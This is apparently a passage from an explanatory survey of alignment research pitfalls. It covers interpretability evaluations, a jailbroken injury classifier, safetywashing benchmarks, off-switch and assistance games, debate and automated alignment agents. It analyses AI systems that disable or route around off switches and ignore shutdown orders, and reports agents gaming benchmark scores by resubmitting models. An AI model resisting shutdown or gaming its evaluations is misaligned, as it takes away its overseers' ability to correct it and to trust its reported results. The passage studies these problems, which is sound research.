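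The second version came close to the ordinary SAE on every measure. It scored 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language French.

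However, the directions in this version were only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, was also trained. Trained directions clearly contribute something, because reconstruction dropped to 0.58 and the fact-editing score to about 0.6 when the directions could not move at all.

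The single-latent detection result is harder to dismiss. At one sparsity setting, the SAE with completely fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Its dictionary had more than 70,000 latents, enough that some will match almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs and are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

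### Why better reconstruction need not help

For years, researchers had judged new SAE designs mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. This measure can miss absorption, since the dictionary with the gap and the one without it both rebuild the activations perfectly. It also gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose two unrelated features each have a strength of 3 when present, and that one is present half the time and the other once in 1,000 texts. Their variances are 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 and 9 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.009. An SAE that misses the rare feature still explains 99.6% of the variance, but it's useless for detecting that feature, which may be the more important of the two if it represents an attempt to deceive someone.

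Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data whose true features they knew. They combined 3,200 features, some much more common than others, into 100 activations, with about 20 features present at a time. They trained four types of SAE on this data, each with the correct number of latents. All four reconstructed the data about equally well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%.

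Real models show a similar split. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million words and word fragments. With 5 million, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but in one design for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the reference SAE. With 50 million, reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's, but the share of close matches was still just 29%. When the researchers chose unusually varied activations instead of a random sample, reconstruction generally got worse, but interpretability scores were higher in 79% of comparisons.

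Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer SAE designs work better as probes, comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Much of the field's effort in that period went into better reconstruction. Newer designs did slightly better under standard conditions, but the trend was too small to be statistically significant.

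## How selected examples and missing baselines inflate a result

Sparse autoencoders owed much of their early reputation to a few hand-picked latents, and lost some of it when linear probes did better at the same tasks. Comparisons with untrained probes similarly hurt the reputation of contrast-consistent search. Both problems occur throughout alignment research. Even when every number in a paper is correct, a result can look larger than it is because the paper shows only the best examples, leaves out a simple baseline, tests on easy data, or measures something that improves whenever models become more capable.

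### Picking winners from a large search

Suppose a researcher looks through an SAE for latents that seem to represent something important, and 5% of latents would look striking by chance. If the researcher checks 50 independent latents, the probability that none looks striking is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The researcher will therefore find at least one striking latent about 92% of the time, even if none of them means anything.

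Readers can allow for this if they know how many latents the researcher examined. Five striking latents out of 50 would be weak evidence, since chance produces five or more in about 10% of such searches, but ten would be strong evidence, since chance produces ten or more in less than one search in 1,000. It also helps to test the striking latents again on fresh texts, because a meaningless latent that passed by luck has only a 5% chance of passing a second, independent test.

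An optimiser carries out the same kind of search much faster, and leaves no record of the candidates it rejected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can mislead researchers who use activation patching, which means saving some of a model's activations from one sentence and inserting them while it processes another. If a model reading "The Colosseum is in" answers "Paris" after receiving activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, those activations seem to carry the location. Some newer methods use an optimiser to find a single direction in the activations that changes the answer when patched.

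Makelov and colleagues illustrate the danger with a toy network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it returns x. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but is 0 for every input. When the input is 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the values for an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two activations adds 2 to each of them, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the third activation, which normally determines the output.

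They found something similar in GPT-2. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and breaks off just as John hands over some milk, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that one layer contributed very little to this prediction. An optimiser still found a direction in that layer which, when patched, cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that later computations ignore, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction found by the same method at a better-chosen place in the network kept nearly all of its effect in this check, so optimisation can also find real structure.

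Some of the researchers who developed the patching method disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks spread information. They note that the 46.7% patch changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect can matter because several components often share a signal.

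Wu and colleagues also object that the check would reject even the third activation in the toy network, which does carry the input, because the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8. But they get 1.8 by leaving the trimmed direction shorter than the original. At full length, the genuine direction and the suspect one both give 5, so the dispute can't be settled with the toy network. The comparison with the whole layer is more informative, and it gives good reason not to treat a large effect from an optimised direction as proof that the layer normally performs that function.

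A high rate of changed answers isn't proof either if the search is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports success rates above 80% in untrained networks with random weights when the method could use non-linear combinations of activations. Restricting the search to linear combinations avoids this problem.

### Leaving out a simple competitor

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that location and showing that the model's behaviour changes. The obvious baseline is the same edit made elsewhere in the model.

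*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for factual knowledge. It examined causal tracing, in which researchers scramble a model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that the model can no longer name the city. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring back the answer "Seattle" appear to hold the fact. The developers of ROME, an editing method, had used averaged tracing results to choose which layer to rewrite, and ROME worked very well at that layer.

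Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. At the default layer, ROME achieved 99% of the possible improvement on average, but it also exceeded 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. Facts with stronger tracing results at the default layer were edited slightly less successfully there (correlation −0.13). Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

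Hase and colleagues also tested four other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening a fact, and tried three other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success. Its measurements may still be correct. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with helping to show which parts of a network carry factual information, and suggest that this is a different question from where an edit will work best. Makelov and colleagues later offered a possible explanation by showing that an edit like ROME's can activate a normally inactive pathway through a layer whether or not the fact is stored there.

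Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in work on truthfulness. An earlier method used linear probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and made the model more truthful by editing them. Using the original type of edit, Wang and Veitch found that the chosen heads did clearly better than random sets of 16. But when they found the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well.

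In one experiment, optimised edits to single attention heads worked as well as retraining the whole model to be truthful for five of 24 heads sampled at random. At that rate, a researcher who tried only ten heads would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that seemed to control truthfulness. The experiment covered one model and one set of questions, but it shows that even a comparison with random locations can mislead if the edits are too weak to show what those locations can do.

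Newer work on translating activations into plain language has also lacked a needed baseline. These methods feed one model's activations to a second model, the verbaliser, and ask it questions about them. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave the verbaliser the original text instead of the activations. They used six sets of questions from earlier studies, about facts such as the currency of a named country. With Llama 3.1, this baseline averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, a method that trains the verbaliser on activations. With Ministral, the baseline scored 0.68 and LIT 0.61. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser has learned anything about the first model beyond the text that model was given.

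Another method in the comparison, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into every layer of the verbaliser in turn and counts the result as correct if *any* of the outputs contains the answer. This is the selection problem again, because with 32 outputs, each with an independent 2% chance of including the right word, the method would score 48% by luck. Even with this rule, Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still describes verbalisers as prone to vague or invented answers, and treats as unresolved how much they add to the input text.

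Some studies of introspection have also lacked a baseline. In one type of experiment, researchers calculate labels from a model's own activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to predict the labels of new texts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that simple classifiers matched or beat the model's predictions when trained on representations of the words from before the network had processed them. Success at the task therefore need not show that the model can observe its internal states. In a variant where the labels were no longer linked to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

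Singh and colleagues also questioned a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. The experiment compared altered activations only with normal ones, so a model could succeed by detecting any anomaly. Singh's team added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but its activations were left alone. Four open-weight models often reported tampering on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish tampering from the prompt's influence. This weakens the interpretation that the Claude models were introspecting, but Singh's team couldn't test the original Claude model, which isn't available outside Anthropic.

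### Testing on easy data

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a system that could continue a story while almost never introducing an injury. A language model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier blocked it if it seemed to introduce an injury. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier would miss, and the team retrained the classifier on what they found. The team did three rounds of this process, which is called adversarial training.

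The system looked extremely reliable on ordinary stories because its threshold was very strict. Of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the final classifier missed two of these. The baseline classifier, which had received no adversarial training, also missed two. Both classifiers blocked anything with an estimated chance of injury above roughly 0.2%, which included about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Because the baseline missed so few injuries at this threshold, the test had almost no room to show an improvement from adversarial training.

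Two misses are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3% of injuries. The researchers would have needed around a million examples to compare classifiers that miss about 20 and 10 injuries instead of two and one.

The training did help against deliberate attacks, which were a harder test. Contractors using a tool that suggested word changes took an average of 13 minutes to fool the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier was more robust but still far from perfectly reliable. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases in which the text only implied an injury.

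After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the attack tool and wrote a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier estimated a 0.10% chance of injury, low enough to let the text through. The team then said its original announcement had been too positive in tone and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved. It suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise text written with the tool.

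The team didn't conclude that adversarial training fails, either. They had used a small classifier, updated it rarely, and trained it mostly on borderline injuries, so better choices might have produced a better result. The team then moved on to simpler tasks where a computer could check for failures automatically.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Scores on a safety benchmark can also rise because models have become better at answering questions in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They used principal component analysis to combine the results of 12 capability tests, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. These scores captured about 71% of the variation between the models' test results.

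They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on each safety benchmark. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 100% when two orders are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. If two orders of five models differ only in that two neighbours swap places, the correlation is 90%. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant greater safety.

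| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
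| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were more closely correlated with general capability than capability tests typically were with each other. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. On the benchmarks in the last two rows of the table, more capable models were *less* safe.

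People often use the Brier score to measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but the score also depends on accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a much better score. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

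A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Testing one model with and without a new safety technique holds much of its capability constant. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is also better for its users, whatever the cause. The problem arises when a developer compares a new model with an older, weaker one and presents the higher score as progress in safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would help, but report that later researchers have often ignored such rules.

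These correlations can also change. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky language questions, may have captured something distinct in earlier models, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Their figures are for 2024 models and would need recalculating for current ones.

### When one example is enough

Researchers sometimes defend a hand-picked result as an existence proof, meaning they only wanted to show that something can happen. If so, it doesn't matter how long they searched. The story about the exploding eyes proves that the injury classifier can miss an obvious death, and would still prove this if the researcher had discarded 1,000 failed attempts first. Claude's repeated references to the Golden Gate Bridge likewise prove that changing one latent can transform a model's behaviour.

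The defence fails when readers need to know how often something happens or whether another method would work better. The bridge latent doesn't show how many other latents would work as well, or whether a prompt would have been more effective. A single success also can't establish a guarantee of safety, although a single failure is enough to refute one.

Even an existence proof needs controls, because the example has to be a real instance of what is claimed. One model that could observe its own activations would prove that such models exist. But if it would also report tampering with its activations when it had only been given an odd prompt, its reports don't establish that it can observe them.

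*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar case about research on AI scheming, in which models seem to deceive people or pursue goals of their own. It compares this research with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which caused great excitement but failed, partly because of researcher bias and unclear standards of evidence. It accepts that publishing preliminary findings can be useful, but calls for proper control conditions and fewer anecdotes.

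*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades such evidence on a scale. On this scale, a study of only one family of models can be used cautiously if its main findings probably hold. Evidence is insufficient if it comes from a single model or scenario, from cherry-picked prompts or results, or from models that probably recognised the test. These standards are sensible for judging how much danger AI systems pose in general. A study that fails them could still prove that one model did something alarming once, which may justify a larger study.

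### Why researchers keep making these mistakes

Cost is the best-documented reason for settling for a test that can't distinguish a team's classifiers. Redwood's team estimated that finding one of the baseline classifier's mistakes would cost about $10,000 in labelling by checking ordinary stories, but about $8 with a contractor using the attack tool. Measuring the ordinary failure rate precisely requires finding many such mistakes, so a small team has a strong financial reason not to do it.

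Ren and colleagues suggest several other incentives. Companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants for safety work, and people tend to count anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. They argue for these explanations but do not measure them, though they give examples of researchers and companies using weaker measures when better ones were available. Early work on whether image classifiers can handle distorted pictures controlled for capability, but later work increasingly used measures that didn't. Google DeepMind reported results from part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison and its scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

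How much short review times contribute is harder to judge. The injury-classifier paper by Ziegler and colleagues, published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already gave readers the comparison they needed in a table showing that the baseline and final classifiers missed the same number of injuries. In the other cases, somebody had to run a new experiment, such as editing hundreds of facts at nine different layers. A reviewer with more time might have asked for that experiment but would rarely have been able to run it.

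## Proposals that move the difficulty somewhere else

The utility indifference theorem assumes a shutdown function, U_S, that nobody knows how to write for an agent acting in the real world. Part of the shutdown problem therefore remained unsolved within that assumption, and a stronger baseline would not have exposed this gap.

A proposal relocates a difficulty when it solves problem A on the condition that B holds, and B contains what made A hard. Nearly every result depends on assumptions, so having one is not a fault in itself. Three questions help to tell whether the proposal has made the problem smaller:

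1. Is B easier than A?
2. Can anyone check B separately, without first solving A?
3. Does the proposal still work when B is only approximately true?

Suppose a company wants to stop paying false expense claims. One manager proposes paying every claim from an honest employee and investigating the rest. This works perfectly if the company has a list of honest employees, but compiling that list is as hard as catching the false claims, and a single dishonest name on it could cost the company an unlimited amount. Another manager proposes paying every claim that matches a bank record. Bank records are easy to get, the bank can confirm them, and if 1% of them are wrong, roughly 1% of the company's decisions will be wrong. Both proposals depend on an assumption, but only the second reduces the company's work.

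### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, an AI tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is, so it has to infer it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a very simple such game to argue that the AI has a reason to keep its off switch.

A robot considering an action can take it without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance it is worth −10.

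| Robot's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person knows whether the action is good and blocks it only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This gives the robot a reason to keep its switch working, which utility indifference does not. The robot loses that reason if the switch goes off at random, because a random shutdown carries no information about what the person wants.

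The robot's reason to wait also depends on how well the person chooses. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once if e is below 40%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it will bypass anyone it expects to be wrong more than 5% of the time.

A robot sometimes shouldn't let a person switch it off. In "The Off-Switch Game," Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But a robot with a bad model of human error could treat a competent adult like the toddler. Designers can't avoid this by making the robot extremely unsure of everything, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions. In the game, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence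 it has.

The designers therefore have to supply a model of how people make mistakes and a prior, meaning the probabilities that the robot gives to different human goals before it sees any evidence. Writing a good prior may well be easier than writing the goals, but the switch now works only if the designers get the prior right.

### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in an assistance game, earlier called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In its example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the person's wishes and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI calculates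 the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

The faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it believes about θ. Nothing the person says can change its choice, because the person's instructions only give it information about θ. In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs the other cases, where the person can gain at most 2. A shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to do better by carrying on and so ignores it.

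A hard-coded override works better. The person orders the safe action and shuts the AI down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But if a faulty AI can find a route around the point where the override applies, it takes that route and causes the large loss again. A simple form of utility indifference also failed if the AI gained even slightly from avoiding the switch.

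The off-switch theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions about the person's goals, and people mainly want an off switch for when an assumption like that fails. Carey accepted that any safety mechanism fails if enough of it is broken, but preferred to depend on one small shutdown module that engineers can verify rather than on an entire prior and reward function. Carey also thought that an assistance game could probably accommodate such a module.

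Checking the AI's model beforehand is difficult. Under one earlier proposal, the AI obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if its model fails to predict the person's choices. In Carey's counterexample, the AI can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as a single action. It sees the person choose that action every time, so its predictions are perfect. After the trial, it always performs the bad version.

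### Fully updated deference

An assistance game can also go wrong without any bug, because the robot waits for the person's decision only while it can learn from it. In the off-switch game, that decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

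In the example with a 60% chance of a good action, waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and read the person's messages to find out for certain whether the action is good, and that doing so subtracts 0.5 from the value. The robot would disable the switch, because acting only if the action is good would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5.

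This may do little harm if the robot's conclusion is correct. Researchers at MIRI worry about an AI that learns everything it can and is still wrong, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. While the AI is unsure of the colour, it has a reason to consult them. Once they tell it "red", it has nothing more to learn from them, and switching it off would only prevent the red paperclips. An AI that foresees this also has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

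The AI defers to people only because it expects their choices to reflect the right goal. If designers tried to keep it uncertain by having it treat people's behaviour as too ambiguous to learn from, it would also have no reason to respond to the off switch.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, replied to this argument in the same article. He objected that the paperclip AI is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero, and said they should start with a broad prior instead. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the AI should propose it and let people refuse unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. He added that if the prior excluded people's true goals but included others that would give them 99.9% of the benefit,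 people would probably still be much better off than without the AI.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence isn't worth collecting. He expected any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle on goals very far from human ones. If somebody did find the right rule, the AI would behave well but still wouldn't let anyone switch it off, so the shutdown problem would remain.

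Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. Russell is right that the paperclip example puts the bad goal in by hand. The 99.9% reply is weaker because it depends on a small mistake in the goal leading to a small loss. In Carey's example, one wrong sign turns a choice between 1 and 2 into a loss of 50. Still, an AI that stays uncertain for years would accept correction throughout, and its designers could use that time to improve the prior.

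### What the person has to know

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

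| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, because running the code is worth −1 on average on the first and 2 on the second. This policy averages 1 over all cases. The person does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best AI for this person therefore bypasses the off switch half the time.

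The AI is helping here, so this isn't a failure of alignment. But a person who sees an AI bypass its off switch can't easily tell whether it had a good reason. Giving the person more information doesn't always help either, since Garber and colleagues found cases where this makes the AI defer less often. The AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. Part of the difficulty has therefore moved to getting an AI to reveal what it knows, the problem that contrast-consistent search tried to solve.

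Assistance games have, however, made real progress in a restricted setting. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without telling it which house the player wanted. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. With a simulated player, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158, and the pair finished 80% of the house instead of 71%. If the assistant built the walls too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the rest. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

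Laidlaw and colleagues write that an accurate model of human behaviour is essential, and they compared several to find out which produced the best assistant. They could check the models separately because they knew which house each player was trying to build, but no one has such a check for a person's goals in general.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Christiano tested whether enough data could supply the missing model of human error by posing a deliberately generous version of the task, called the easy goal inference problem. The AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after seeing anything, and it has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

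The table can be used to predict the person perfectly, but an AI that only predicts people can only imitate them. To do better than a person at, say, running a company, it has to know which of the person's decisions were mistakes. More accurate predictions don't reveal this, because predicting what a person will do does not distinguish their mistakes from their good decisions. Christiano concluded that the model of human error is "the main affair", and doubted that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. In narrow tasks, such as driving, people act sensibly enough for a simple error model to work.

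Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state a similar argument mathematically. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores how good each choice is, and a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

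Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. They might value tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and always choose the best option. They would behave the same way if they valued tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and always chose the worst option, or if they had no preferences and chose tea by reflex. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal.

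Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its shortest description can't be much shorter than that of the behaviour itself. The tea reflex adds almost nothing to that minimum, while a realistic account of someone's values and biases adds a great deal. The explanation in which the person wants the exact opposite and always chooses the worst option needs only two extra minus signs. Description lengths vary with the programming language, so this part of the argument is only semi-formal and holds for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable.

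The result makes Russell's broad prior less reassuring. A prior that includes people's true goals will normally also include the opposite goals, and no one can tell the two apart from behaviour without an assumption about how people err. It may still be possible to find such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so these people must already share such assumptions, and designers could try to build them in. Assuming that people usually choose sensibly would rule out the possibility that a person always chooses what is worst by their own goals, but it wouldn't settle whether somebody who works 80 hours a week is ambitious or making a mistake.

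### Debates with a flaw nobody can find

Other proposals are meant to help people judge answers they can't check themselves. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The judge can't follow all of a 1,000-step argument. But if an honest debater can always tell which half contains an error, it can lead the judge to the error in about ten rounds, because halving 1,000 steps ten times leaves about one.

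Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with an error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that the number is composite but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always say which one would be able to factor RSA-2048.

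If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error in an unknown place, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest argument contains a hidden error, so the judge hears much the same thing from both sides. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would fool anyone in practice, because factoring is recognisably hard. But in their experiments with human debaters, they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they couldn't distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

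Early theoretical results on debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error in an argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote that their hope of doing without this assumption had been "overly optimistic". Debate was supposed to help people judge answers too hard for them to judge alone, but it worked only if a debater could solve problems that may be too hard for the AI.

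*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) replaces that assumption with a weaker one. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. An honest prover can win if it can break the argument into solvable parts in a stable way, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using about as much computation as its opponent, even when the argument is not stable.

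Some true answers have only unstable arguments, and the method rejects them. Nobody knows how many important questions this excludes, so the difficulty remains. But the new assumption is precise enough to study separately, and when it fails, people miss a correct answer instead of accepting a false one. That failure is much better than the one in Carey's example, where the AI causes a large loss when its reward function is wrong.

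### Handing the research to AI

The most ambitious version of this strategy is to let AI systems do the alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested it on ten problems, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading earlier work, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model, and sharing results. The researchers scored the agents on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

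The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly carried over to longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

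Claude Sonnet 5 also created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how aligned the model is in general.

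These are substantial results on problems that people can already measure. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve, and some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have one. Others might appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment much slower than the study's 30-minute training runs. The quality of the measures also matters, because optimising for a single benchmark didn't produce improvements that carried over. People still have to decide what to measure and whether the measurements are good enough, which was already the hard part of measuring progress in alignment.

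Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

Even if nobody cheats and every paper the agents write is sound, someone still has to combine the papers into a judgement about whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can go badly wrong. For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and each of ten papers, on its own, would double the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and count as a single piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of danger is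 33%. Papers from copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect the agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but alignment developers might release a dangerous model before that happens. Debate and similar methods could help by breaking a judgement into parts. Bowkis and colleagues consider this worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't think existing methods can combine the separate judgements when the evidence overlaps in unknown ways.

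### When moving the difficulty is progress

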